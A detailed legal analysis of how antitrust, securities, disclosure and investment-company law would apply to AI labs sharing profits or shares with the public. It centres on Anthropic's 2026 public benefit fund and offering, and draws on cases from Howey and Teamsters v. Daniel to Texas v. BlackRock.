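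The FTC staff published their findings in January 2025. The partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment and gave the cloud companies rights to revenue, consultation and, in some cases, exclusivity. The staff worried that the deals could limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for the AI companies to change cloud providers, and reveal sensitive information to the cloud companies. The staff did not conclude that any partnership was unlawful.

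All five commissioners voted to issue the report, but two of them, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected that the section on possible future harms was too speculative. Ferguson has since become chairman. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who ran the agency when the inquiry began, told Axios during the week of Anthropic's offering that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had feared.

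After winning its case over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department asked the judge in November 2024 to make Google sell its AI investments. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would harm it, and the department dropped the request in March 2025.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed several partnerships under UK merger law, which applies only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another. In September 2024 it ended its review of Amazon's investment in Anthropic because Anthropic's British sales were below the £70 million threshold and the companies' combined share of supply was too small. Two months later it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained outright control.

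The British decisions were about whether the authority could intervene, so they are weak evidence that the stakes are harmless. The material influence test also excludes a purely silent stake, even if that stake affects the holder's incentives. Section 7 can apply to such a stake, but the US authorities have not brought a case against any of these partnerships. In the 2024 joint statement, the CMA and its counterparts warned that major firms could use investments to "undermine or coopt competitive threats".

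### A trust that elects directors at two labs

A shareholder with voting rights can also connect two companies by choosing directors for both. Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at once. The plaintiff does not have to prove that the shared director did any harm. The ban applies only to companies whose capital and accumulated profits exceed a threshold, currently a little over $50 million. Every leading lab exceeds it.

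It also has exceptions for companies that barely compete. One applies if either company's competing sales are below 2% of its total sales. A conglomerate with $700 billion of annual revenue could therefore have almost $14 billion of sales that compete with a lab's and still share a director with it. Two specialised labs could not use this exception, because nearly everything they sell competes with the other's products.

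Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. If a similar trust had this power at two competing labs and put the same person on both boards, the appointment would almost certainly violate antitrust law, even if that person were a safety expert with no financial interest in either lab. The usual remedy is for the director to resign from one board.

If the trust chose different people for each board, the outcome would be less certain. The FTC and the Justice Department argue that an organisation can "serve" on two boards through deputies who represent it. A federal court in New York let a claim based on this theory proceed in 2003, but courts have rarely ruled on the theory. The trust would be safer if it chose independent directors and gave them no instructions. Directors who reported to the trustees every month would look much more like deputies.

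Even if it nominates different directors at each lab, a trust that elects a majority of both boards can replace either board until the labs follow the same plan. The authorities could therefore treat its second controlling share much like a merger under section 7. The trustees could reply that they gain nothing from higher prices because their shares carry no economic rights. That weakens the motive for harming customers, but the trust could still tell both labs to slow down. Its good intentions would be no better a defence than the engineers' safety argument, which the Supreme Court rejected. Giving each lab its own trust, with different trustees, would avoid this problem.

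### What common ownership does to prices

Unlike Google, a neutral fund with shares in every lab has no AI business of its own, so it has no product like Gemini whose price it could raise to send customers to Claude. If it also has no votes, O'Brien and Salop's adjustment is zero, however many shares it holds. Harm can then arise only if the labs' managers compete less to please an owner who gains when all the labs do well.

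The best-known evidence that this happens comes from airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested whether fares on American routes between 2001 and 2014 were higher where the same investment firms owned more of the competing airlines. They estimated that fares were 3% to 7% higher than under separate ownership. They again found an effect when they studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another large asset manager, which was unrelated to airlines but increased common ownership more on some routes than on others.

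Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reached the opposite conclusion in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). The measure that Azar and colleagues used combines ownership with the airlines' market shares. Market shares depend on fares and demand, so the measure can move with fares even if ownership has no effect. Dennis and colleagues found that the market shares, not the ownership part, produced the correlation between the measure and fares.

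Critics also doubt that fund managers would ever tell an airline what to charge on one route. Supporters reply that common ownership could weaken competition without such instructions. Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer and colleagues found in 2023 that companies with more common owners tie executives' pay less closely to performance, which could lead the executives to compete less aggressively. The evidence is still too mixed to predict that a public fund would raise the price of AI.

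The standard measure also gives odd results for such a fund. It assumes that managers weigh each owner's interests in proportion to its votes. Suppose the fund owns 10% of each lab, with voting rights, and millions of small investors own the rest. The small investors hardly count in the formula, so it predicts that each lab's managers care about rivals' profits as much as their own, as if all the labs had merged. If each lab also has a founder who owns 30% of that lab and nothing in the others, the predicted weight on a rival's profits falls from 100% to 10%. At a company like Anthropic, whose founders control the general vote, the fund's votes would probably matter even less.

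### Texas v. BlackRock

In the most important current lawsuit on common ownership, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024. The three firms manage index funds that own large stakes in competing American coal companies. The states allege that the firms used those stakes to push the companies to produce less coal, which raised energy prices, and presented this as climate policy.

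In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, including the claim that the firms had jointly used their stock to try to lessen competition, as Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025) reported. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025), the judge relied on allegations that the firms joined climate initiatives, made parallel public commitments, met the coal companies' managers and voted alike on disclosure. The states still have to prove these allegations.

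In February 2026, Vanguard settled with the states, which by then numbered thirteen. It paid $29.5 million and promised to leave climate commitments and act passively. It also agreed not to sell shares, or threaten to sell them, to change how companies behave (NYU Stern, *Vanguard Settles on ESG*, 2026). BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the case. In March they asked the judge to dismiss part of it, and the states filed their opposition on 13 April, the latest filing in the Climate Litigation Database. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December.

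The case matters for an AI fund because the alleged purpose was public-spirited. A fund that owned part of every lab and urged them all to delay their next models would be doing roughly what the states accuse BlackRock of doing with coal. It would also struggle to claim that it held its shares solely for investment. Asking one lab to publish a safety report, or to pay the dividend it had promised, would be much less risky.

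### Votes, no votes, or a planned sale

The design of a public fund can reduce these risks, but each design has a cost.

| Design | Main antitrust risk | Main cost to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps shares with votes | The fund steers competing labs in the same direction | Managing the fund's influence takes lawyers and restraint |
| Keeps shares without votes | The fund passes information between labs or gains leverage through other contracts | The fund can't replace directors who never pay dividends |
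| Sells its shares on a schedule | The fund uses sales as a threat, or sells to a competitor | The fund misses later growth |

A fund with voting shares could protect the public from founders who wanted to keep all the money inside the company. It could limit the antitrust risk by voting only on matters that affect its rights as a shareholder, or by letting separate trustees vote its shares in each lab. But at a lab whose founders hold 50.1% of the votes, a fund with 5% would take on legal risk and gain very little influence.

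For most purposes, non-voting shares seem the better choice. The fund should still avoid receiving unpublished forecasts from several labs, since it could unintentionally pass information between them. It should also avoid lending to them. In the Kentucky case, the cooperative could not avoid a trial by giving up its votes, partly because it was also a financier.

Read literally, the exception for investors does not cover a fund that received its shares as a gift, because it applies to people "purchasing" stock. A judge would probably still apply it to a passive charity, particularly since gifts of shares are exempt from the filing rules. A fund that is part of the federal government may not need the exception. In *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws did not apply to the Postal Service because it was part of the government. A separately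 incorporated fund might not get the same treatment, and a private one may also have to comply with the securities rules for investment companies.

A fund that sells its shares gradually reduces whatever common interest it creates, but it may miss large gains. Suppose it receives $50 billion of stock in lab A and sells a tenth of the original shares each year. If A's value stays flat for five years and then rises tenfold, the fund collects $25 billion from the first half of its shares and $250 billion from the second. That totals $275 billion, compared with $500 billion if it had kept all its shares. The reason for giving the public shares is that AI might become enormously valuable, so selling early defeats much of the purpose.

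The fund should fix its schedule for selling shares in advance. A fund that can sell $50 billion of stock whenever it likes can lower a lab's share price, which gives it influence even without votes. Vanguard had to give up that kind of pressure in its settlement. The fund should also refuse to sell a large block to another lab. If the shares gained votes on sale, as Anthropic's Class N shares generally do, the buyer would have both an incentive to compete less with the company and a say in who runs it.

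## When a right to future AI profits is a security

A lab or a government could also give people shares or claims on profits directly, without a fund. President Trump said in June that he would talk to AI companies about giving Americans equity, but the legal mechanism was unclear (Stan 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Anthropic has said that its fund might make "direct distributions to specific populations", but it did not specify cash or stock, which matters because stock, unlike cash, is a security.

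### Shares and citrus groves

The Securities Act's list of securities includes stock. *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), a release from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, repeats the Supreme Court's five typical features of stock. Stock typically pays dividends out of profits, can be sold, can be pledged for a loan, carries votes in proportion to the number of shares, and can rise in value. Non-voting shares lack one of these features, but a court would still readily recognise them as stock.

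However, calling something "stock" does not by itself make it a security. In *United Housing Foundation v. Forman* (1975), tenants of a New York housing cooperative had to buy "stock" to get an apartment, at $450 a room. It paid no dividends, and a tenant who left had to offer it back at the original price. The Supreme Court held that the stock was not a security, because the tenants bought it to get somewhere to live.

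The list also includes the *investment contract*, a catch-all for interests without a familiar name. The U.S. Supreme Court set the test for one in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946). A Florida company sold strips of citrus grove, some smaller than an acre, mostly to business and professional people who lived elsewhere. Most buyers also signed a contract, generally for ten years, under which a sister company grew the fruit, pooled the harvest and paid them a share of the profit. The Court held that the buyers had invested in a fruit business and that the land was incidental.

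Under the *Howey* test, an investment contract exists when people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. A claim on lab A's profits easily meets most of these conditions, because its holders all depend on the same company, hope it will earn more, and leave the work to its managers. Whether the claim is a security therefore depends mainly on whether the holders invested anything.

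### The truck driver's pension

The leading case on that point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Teamsters v. Daniel* (1979). John Daniel had driven trucks in Chicago for more than twenty years. His employers paid into a union pension fund, and he paid nothing. The fund required twenty years of continuous service and refused him a pension because he had a seven-month gap in 1960 and 1961, which arose partly because his employer's bookkeeper had embezzled money. He sued for securities fraud, arguing that the union had misled him about what his interest was worth.

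Two lower courts agreed with Daniel that his interest in the pension was a security, but the Supreme Court did not. In its earlier cases, each investor had given up "some tangible and definable consideration" for the interest. Daniel had sold his labour to earn a living, and nobody could identify which part of it he had exchanged for the pension. The employers' payments were not an investment on any one driver's behalf either, because a driver with forty years of service would have received the same pension as one with twenty.

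The Court also doubted that Daniel expected profits in the relevant sense. Over 22 years the fund had earned $31 million on its investments and received $153 million from employers, so investment returns made up only about a sixth of the total. Whether a driver got a pension depended more on his own record of service than on how well the trustees invested.

This part of the decision helps the labs less than the first part, because the value of a claim on lab A's profits depends entirely on how well A does. The labs' best argument is that the recipients paid nothing.

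The Court added in a footnote that an investment can consist of goods or services, so the argument is weaker if people work for their claims. *Pension Plan Interests*, a chapter in a legal treatise, contrasts *Daniel* with *Uselton v. Commercial Lovelace Motor Freight* (1991), in which an appeals court found that interests in a voluntary plan to which employees contributed were securities.

### Five things a lab could give away

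The table applies these rules to five possible gifts. A *sale*, under the Securities Act, includes any disposal of a security "for value".

| What people receive | Is it a security? | Is giving it away a sale? | If they give data, labour or publicity for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | No | No | The lab is buying something, not selling a security |
| A claim they cannot transfer | Probably not | No, unless it is a security | It may become a security |
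| A claim they can trade | Probably | Only if the lab gets value | Probably a sale |
| Shares | Yes | Only if the lab gets value | A sale, in the SEC's view |
| A digital token with a right to profits | Yes | Only if the lab gets value | A sale, in the SEC's view |

*Cash* is not covered by securities law because the recipient gets no lasting claim. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, but they own no shares in the state's fund and have no secure right to the next payment. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for dividends, and the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto in 2017.

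A *non-transferable claim* would give people a firmer right. Suppose lab A promises to divide whatever it owes under the 2020 schedule equally among 340 million Americans. On a profit of $2,526 billion, each would receive about $776 that year. If nobody pays for the claim and nobody can sell it, *Daniel* strongly supports the view that it is not a security, since the plaintiff in that case had at least worked for his pension and his interest in it still was not a security.

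Companies already use a similar instrument in mergers. A *contingent value right* pays the former stockholders of an acquired company more if something happens later, such as the approval of a drug. In letters dating from the late 1980s, the SEC's staff accepted that such rights were not securities when five factors were present:

- The right was an integral part of the price paid in the merger.
- It carried no votes or dividends.
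- It bore no stated rate of interest.
- Holders could not transfer it, except by operation of law, as when someone inherits it.
- No certificate represented it.

Lab A could easily design its claim to satisfy the last four factors, but not the first, because there is no merger. The first factor helps to show that holders did not buy the right as a separate investment, though, and that is even clearer when they got it for free. The letters don't bind a court, so lab A would probably want its own letter before it made a promise to 340 million people.

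The answer could change if people gave something up for the claim. Suppose a lab offers freelancers who label its training data a choice between $20 an hour and $12 an hour plus a claim on future profits. Those who choose the claim give up $8 an hour for it, the kind of definable price that was missing in *Daniel*. If the lab instead gave every freelancer the claim on top of the usual fee, the case would look more like Daniel's pension. A user who lets the lab train on their conversations falls between the two, because the data have value but few users could say how much.

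A *tradable claim* is much more likely to be a security. In the earlier example of a lab with a 5% chance of a windfall from 2036, each American's claim would be worth about $165 today, and people who needed money might sell theirs. Buyers would be paying cash in the hope of profits from the lab's work, which meets every part of the *Howey* test. A lab that designed its claims for trading should expect a court to treat them as securities from the start.

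The Securities Act also lists any "certificate of interest or participation in any profit-sharing agreement", which sounds much like a tradable claim. The SEC and CFTC maintain that this phrase covers nothing that isn't also an investment contract, and cite a footnote in *Daniel*. The footnote is thin support because it records that Daniel himself did not seriously argue that the phrase was broader, so the question is still somewhat open for a plaintiff who does.

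When contingent value rights are tradable, companies register them. Bristol-Myers Squibb issued such rights when it bought the drug company Celgene in 2019, and they traded on the New York Stock Exchange. Each right would have paid $9 if regulators had approved three drugs by set dates. One approval came 36 days late, so the rights expired worthless and the company saved about $6.4 billion. The holders' trustee sued, alleging that the company had not tried hard enough to meet the deadline. People with claims on an AI lab's windfall would face the same problem, because the lab would control much of what triggered the payment.

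### The "free stock" cases

Shares are securities however people get them, so the question is whether giving them away can count as selling them. The SEC decided in 1999 that it often does, and on 22 July it announced settlements over four internet giveaways of "free stock" (SEC, 1999). One promoter had offered shares in a nonexistent company that was supposed to return to the Moon.

The SEC's *Web Works Marketing.com, Inc. and Trace D. Cornell* (1999) sets out the reasoning in another of the four cases. Web Works sold long-distance telephone service from its founder's home. Anyone who registered on its website got three shares, plus one for each person they referred, up to ten. Anyone who signed up for telephone service got 25 shares, and another 25 after six months. The website suggested that a share was worth $38.40. The company had 35 customers and had taken in $26.

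Web Works received no cash for the shares, but it gained visitors and publicity for a possible stock-market listing. The SEC found that a gift of stock is a sale when its purpose is "to advance the donor's economic objectives" rather than generosity. The shares for telephone customers were an easier case, because the Securities Act conclusively presumes that a security given as a bonus with a purchase has been sold. Web Works also could not use the exemptions for private offerings, because it had offered the shares to everyone on the internet.

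In all four cases, people had to provide personal information to get their shares, and the SEC called that information valuable. Its staff had already objected to similar plans. WilmerHale's *SEC Cracks Down on Internet Stock Giveaways* describes one, a car-referral service's plan to give stock to anyone who registered on its website or referred others. FindLaw's *Free Stock Offerings On The Internet* describes another, a company's planned lottery for people who filled in a form, with the winners sharing 8% of its stock.

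If Anthropic's fund divided its 846.8 million shares equally among 340 million Americans, each would get about two and a half, worth a little over $200 at the offering price. People would have to identify themselves to receive the shares. Collecting a name and address only to deliver a gift seems different from collecting them for marketing. But if people also had to open a Claude account, the giveaway would closely resemble the one in Web Works.

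A board that gives shares away, even without conditions, can protect itself against its stockholders by recording its business reasons. Under the SEC's theory, however, those reasons are evidence that the company was advancing its own economic aims and so was selling the shares. A public benefit corporation can more easily cite its public purpose, but few boards would claim to have had no commercial reason at all.

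How far the theory reaches is uncertain. All four cases settled without anyone admitting or denying the findings, so no court reviewed them. The benefits to Web Works were also specific, whereas a lab that gave shares to a whole country would gain mostly general goodwill. The SEC has also counted the creation of a public market for a company's shares as a benefit, but a company that is already listed, like Anthropic, would not gain that.

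If the gift counts as a sale, the company must register the shares or find an exemption. Registration would be an expense but not a serious obstacle for a large listed lab, which already publishes audited accounts. Recipients would also have little reason to sue over a failure to register, because the usual remedy is a refund and they paid nothing. The SEC could still sue, and it could sue over false or incomplete statements even if the shares were exempt from registration.

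### Tokens

A *digital token* is an entry on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. Recording a claim on profits as a token does not change whether the claim is a security. The March 2026 release from the SEC and CFTC treats a token that represents a security as a security, and its categories of non-security tokens exclude any token that carries a right to a business's future income, profits or assets.

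The release is more lenient about "airdrops", in which a company sends free tokens to many people. If the token is not a security and recipients give no money, goods or services in exchange, they have made no investment, so the *Howey* test is not met. A company may reward people who tested its system last year if it did not announce the reward beforehand to attract them. But if it promises tokens to anyone who tests the system next month, the interpretation no longer covers the airdrop.

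A lab could rely on the SEC's interpretation for a token that gives people a month's use of its model, since such a token resembles a ticket more than an investment. It could probably also send these tokens to users whose past conversations had helped to train the model. The interpretation does not cover free tokens that carry a share of profits, and it leaves the SEC's views on what counts as a sale unchanged, so the reasoning of the 1999 cases would apply to those tokens. The interpretation does not bind courts, as Mondaq notes in *SEC releases Commission interpretation on application of securities laws to digital assets*.

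In August the SEC proposed new rules for tokens, including an exemption for start-ups. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes New “Regulation Crypto Assets”* says the exemption expressly covers airdrops. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, a company could use it only once for the same or a substantially similar token, and would have to certify that it intended to fulfil its promises to investors within four years. The exemption would not help a lab that wanted to share profits because, as Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026) explains, the proposal leaves out tokenised securities and tokens bundled with shares or debt.

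### Hundreds of millions of holders

Even if a gift of shares is not a sale, it can oblige a private company to start publishing its accounts. Under section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, a company with more than $10 million in assets must register a class of equity and file annual and quarterly reports once 2,000 people hold that class, or 500 people who are not *accredited investors*. Accredited investors are mostly people with high incomes or more than $1 million in wealth, not counting their home. Congress set these thresholds in 2012. The earlier limit was 500 holders of any kind, and Google and Facebook both faced reporting duties under it at about the time they went public.

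A private lab can have thousands of employees who own its stock, because shares from employee pay plans generally don't count toward the number of shareholders at which a company must register its stock with the SEC. Shares given to the public do count, so a lab that gave one share to each household in a small town could exceed that limit. The SEC's rules also treat a certificate of participation in a profit-sharing agreement as equity, so a tradable claim on profits could count as well, though a non-transferable claim that is not a security would not.

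The lab could avoid the threshold by giving the shares to a trust for the public, because the rules count a trust as one holder. But if the lab knows that the trust is mainly a way to avoid section 12(g), each beneficiary counts as a holder. A trust that chose recipients and made grants would clearly have another purpose, while one that kept an account for each citizen and passed on every dividend would look more like an attempt to avoid the rule. The citizens' interests in that second kind of trust might also be securities themselves.

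The threshold makes no difference to a listed lab, which already files reports. Serving so many owners would still be expensive. If keeping in touch with each of 340 million stockholders cost $1 a year, the total would be $340 million a year, or about half a percent of the value of the shares in Anthropic's fund at the offering price.

### When a fund becomes an investment company

A fund that keeps its shares in the labs faces a different statute, the Investment Company Act of 1940, which mainly regulates mutual funds but can also cover a business that never meant to be one. The Act generally covers a company that holds investments if *investment securities* make up more than 40% of its assets, not counting cash and government bonds. A fund whose only assets were 5% stakes in labs A, B and C would be at 100%.

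The Act treats a company as a fund's subsidiary if the fund owns at least half of its voting shares, and stakes in subsidiaries usually don't count as investment securities. Senator Sanders's 50% levy would meet that threshold if the shares carried votes. Non-voting shares best limit antitrust risk, but they would count as investment securities however many the fund held, so the fund could not use the subsidiary exclusion to avoid the 40% test.

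A fund covered by the Act must register with the SEC, have a minimum share of independent directors and limit its borrowing. It generally cannot issue its own shares in return for services, which would rule out paying data workers with stakes in the fund. If it owns 5% or more of a lab's voting shares, the lab becomes its affiliate, and the Act restricts deals between them. A fund that does not register when required may be unable to enforce its contracts.

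Most public funds could avoid these rules. The Act does not apply to the federal government, the states, or corporations they wholly own, so a federal wealth fund would be exempt, as Alaska's is. It also excludes organisations run exclusively for charitable and similar purposes, if they don't distribute earnings to private individuals as a company does to its owners. The OpenAI Foundation should qualify. A private fund that paid every citizen the same dividend, rich or poor, might not, because regular payments to people who aren't in need look more like investment returns than charity.

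Anthropic's fund is a company with one owner, so it could probably use the exemption for private funds that have no more than 100 owners and make no public offering. The fund could keep that exemption if it handed out cash or shares in Anthropic, but would lose it if it gave 10,000 displaced workers ownership of the fund itself. The SEC can also exempt a fund that doesn't qualify for any existing exemption if it finds that doing so is in the public interest.

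### Alaska's precedent

Congress once gave shares to a whole population and exempted those shares from securities law. In 1971 it settled Alaska Natives' land claims by transferring about 44 million acres and $962.5 million, mainly to new corporations that Alaska Natives would own. These included twelve regional corporations in Alaska and some 200 village corporations. Congress also provided for a thirteenth regional corporation for Alaska Natives living outside the state. Roughly 80,000 people enrolled, and each generally received 100 shares in a regional corporation.

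The *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act*, as amended, exempts Alaska Native corporations from the Securities Act, the Securities Exchange Act and the Investment Company Act. Without the exemption, the regional corporations would have passed the holder threshold on the day they issued their shares. In exchange, stockholders cannot sell their shares. They can leave them to heirs or give them to close relatives, but heirs who are not Native or descended from Natives generally get no vote. Congress first planned to end the ban on sales after twenty years, but later decided to keep it unless a corporation's stockholders voted to lift it, in which case the corporation would also lose its exemption.

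The Act also requires a form of profit pooling. Each of the twelve regional corporations must divide 70% of its revenue from timber and minerals among all twelve, in proportion to the number of people enrolled in each. The corporations litigated for about a decade over how to calculate that revenue before settling in 1982. A fund that relied on several labs' profits could face similar disputes.

Fixing the list of owners on one date also left out children born after 18 December 1971, who received shares only if they inherited them or the existing stockholders voted to issue more. Several corporations have since issued new shares, which divides the profits among more people. A yearly cash dividend avoids this problem because the government can add each new child to the list.

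The Alaska precedent would fit a new corporation that held shares in the labs better than the labs themselves. The Alaska corporations had no outside investors at the start, whereas a lab's other shares trade every day and their buyers need the protection that an exemption would remove. Congress could exempt only the new corporation, give each citizen one share that nobody could sell, and leave the labs under the ordinary rules. Citizens would still need to know what they owned. For this reason, Congress requires each of the Alaska corporations to send its stockholders an annual report with substantially the same information as a public company's.

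## What companies must tell investors, and when holders count as a group

Citizens who receive shares need to know what they own, and investors in a lab need to know how much the lab has promised to other people. A company's disclosure duties mostly concern *material* facts. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on how likely the event is and how large it would be.

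### When a promise to give is material

Anthropic's $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs is about 0.6% of the $33.24 billion in revenue that SmartAsset reports for the first nine months of 2026, so few investors would care about it. The shares in Anthropic's public benefit fund were worth about $70 billion at the offering, more than twice that revenue. They make up 4.7% of the company, counting stock options and convertible notes. Without the fund's shares, each remaining share would have been worth about $87 instead of $83.

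Investors lose that $4 only if the shares, or the money from selling them, leave the company. Pollard and Grantham-Philips note that a private foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year, which would be about $3.5 billion here. A limited liability company like Anthropic's fund has no minimum. To value the pledge, investors therefore need to know who decides when the fund gives, so the fund's governance is probably material too.

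A windfall clause can start out immaterial and become material later. In the earlier example, the clause had an expected cost of $56 billion for a lab with a 5% chance of a windfall from 2036. With a 0.1% chance, the cost would be about $1.1 billion, or 0.1% of the value of a lab worth $1 trillion. The lab could reasonably leave that cost out of its reports until the windfall looked likely. Small gifts can also be material for other reasons, for example if a director runs the charity that receives them.

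### Where the promise must appear

A company going public describes material promises in its *prospectus*, the document it uses to offer shares. A pledge of shares belongs in the description of the company's stock and probably among the *risk factors*, the section on what could go wrong for investors. Management must also discuss known commitments and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect the company's finances. Once listed, the company must generally report within four business days a material contract outside its ordinary business, and it updates its other disclosures in periodic reports.

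The financial statements alone may show little. Under US accounting rules, a company records an unconditional promise to give as an expense when it makes the promise, but records a conditional one only when the condition is met. A windfall clause might therefore produce no expense for decades. A transfer of shares to a wholly owned subsidiary also cancels out in the group's accounts. Investors therefore depend on the written disclosures.

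### Aspirations, commitments and liability

Companies are rarely liable for vague statements of good intentions. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit over Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics, which its chief executive had allegedly violated, because the code was "inherently aspirational". Pollard and Grantham-Philips report that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Associated Press in May that she expected the company's success to help everyone share in AI's prosperity. A court would probably consider that remark aspirational too.

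A pledge of 5% of a company's shares is specific enough for investors to rely on, and a court can check the initial number of shares. But Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that Anthropic's plan "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". That description fits the later 2% steps. They are at the board's discretion, so a company would mislead investors by describing them as certain.

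In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it proves wrong, but it can mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis. If a lab writes that it "believes" its fund will donate $5 billion next year, but its board has already refused to approve any grants, the statement could mislead investors even if its writer was optimistic.

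Section 11 of the Securities Act imposes the strictest liability. If the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains a material error or omits a material fact that the rules require, buyers can sue without proving that the company knew about the problem. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot use this defense.

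If a lab with Anthropic's numbers left its fund out of the prospectus, and its shares fell from the $83 offering price to $79 when investors found out, the claim could reach about $4.5 billion, because Anthropic and its existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public. Section 11 damages depend on a fall below the offering price, though. Zinner reports that Anthropic's shares ended trading at $88.91 on the day the offering closed, so a buyer at $83 had no loss to recover at that point.

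For most statements after an offering, investors rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which requires proof of intent or recklessness. Silence also carries less legal risk than it does in an offering. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates the rule's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

A company can also commit fraud by making a promise it secretly intends to break. In *Wharf v. United International Holdings* (2001), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a Hong Kong company that had sold an option to buy 10% of the stock in its new cable television business, which it never intended to honour. Investors would struggle to use this case against a lab that broke a promise to give to charity, because they usually gain when a company keeps the money. They would need to show that the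 broken promise lowered the share price, perhaps because staff left or Congress responded with a tax. They would have a much more natural claim if the lab had made a gift and hidden it.

### No protection for forecasts in a first offering

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies some protection for *forward-looking statements*, such as forecasts and plans. A listed company can avoid private liability for a forecast if it adds meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The Act excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic could not use this protection for statements about the fund's future growth in its November prospectus. OpenAI, which is planning an offering for next year, would be in the same position.

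Courts still recognise an older doctrine under which specific warnings can make a forecast immaterial. But a general statement that "plans may change" would not help much, nor would describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Alphabet because it had warned that privacy failures could occur but had not disclosed one it had already found. A lab could face the same claim if it wrote that it "may" transfer shares to a fund after it had already transferred them.

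### Anthropic's announcement and its filing

Anthropic announced the pledge on 18 October and publicly filed its registration statement eight days later. At the time of the announcement, stockholders had not yet approved the pledge and the baseline for later steps was undecided. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic had put a specific number of shares into the fund by the time of the filing. Disclosing a number of shares is more useful than disclosing a percentage, because investors can calculate how each later share sale changes the fund's stake.

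Anthropic also said that the fund and earlier pledges together would commit roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. Reuters, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Announces 'Public Benefit Fund', Committing 5% of Its Shares* (2026), explains that this includes the co-founders' pledges to donate 80% of their equity and a programme that matches employees' donations. The fund accounts for 5% of the company's shares and the co-founders' pledges for about 8%, which leaves around 7% for employees and matching. Other stockholders lose nothing when founders give away their own shares, but they bear the cost when the company matches a gift. A prospectus that gave only the total would omit what investors most need to know, which is how much the company gives and how much individuals give from their own shares.

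The risk factors also differ in tone from the announcement. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counts more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including a warning that voting stockholders may find it hard to replace directors. Stockholders who think the board is giving too much to the fund may therefore have little power to stop it.

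Mowshowitz complains that the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that the company can claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal company. A lab could be tempted to describe its giving in a similar way, stressing its generosity when it addresses the public and its discretion over giving when it addresses investors. Investors' lawyers will compare the two descriptions, even if both are true.

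Anthropic also promised more details on the fund's structure, governance and valuation milestones "in the coming months", a period that included the offering. If the board had settled the baseline before the registration statement took effect on 18 November, the company should have disclosed it there. The two readings of the growth rule differed by $240 billion in the earlier example, which would probably matter to investors. If the board had not settled the baseline, the company only had to make clear that it was undecided. A listed company that settles it later generally can't tell favoured investors first, because the SEC's Regulation FD bars selective disclosure.

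### Publicity before an offering

Section 5 of the Securities Act bars a company from offering shares to the public before it files a registration statement. The SEC reads "offer" to include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares, so such publicity before filing is also a violation, which lawyers call *gun-jumping*. The table shows how these limits apply to Anthropic's offering.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the company could generally publish |
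|---|---|---|
| 1 June | It submitted a confidential draft to the SEC | A bare notice of the offering, and ordinary business news |
| 18 October | It announced the fund | The same |
| 26 October | It filed publicly | Written offers that met the SEC's prospectus rules |
| 18 November | The registration took effect | Sales, with a final prospectus |

A company normally publishes little at that stage. In its June notice, Anthropic (2026) wrote two short paragraphs, cited the SEC's Rule 135, and gave neither a price nor the number of shares. When Anthropic (2026) announced the price in November, it said it was making the offering "only by means of a prospectus".

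The October pledge fits the SEC's standard safe harbours poorly. One protects statements made more than 30 days before the public filing that do not mention the offering, but the pledge came only eight days before the filing. Another protects factual information that a company regularly releases to customers and suppliers, but a first-ever gift of 5% of the company is not a regular announcement.

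A statement can fall outside a safe harbour without being an illegal offer. Lise Buyer, who advises companies on listings, told CNBC that the timing was both mandatory for the offering and "beneficial from an image perspective", according to Slashdot. A critic could cite her comment about image. Anthropic also wrote that the fund's share could rise as the company grew, which might interest investors. But a gun-jumping claim looks weak because the main news was that other people would receive part of the company, which is an unusual way to promote stock.

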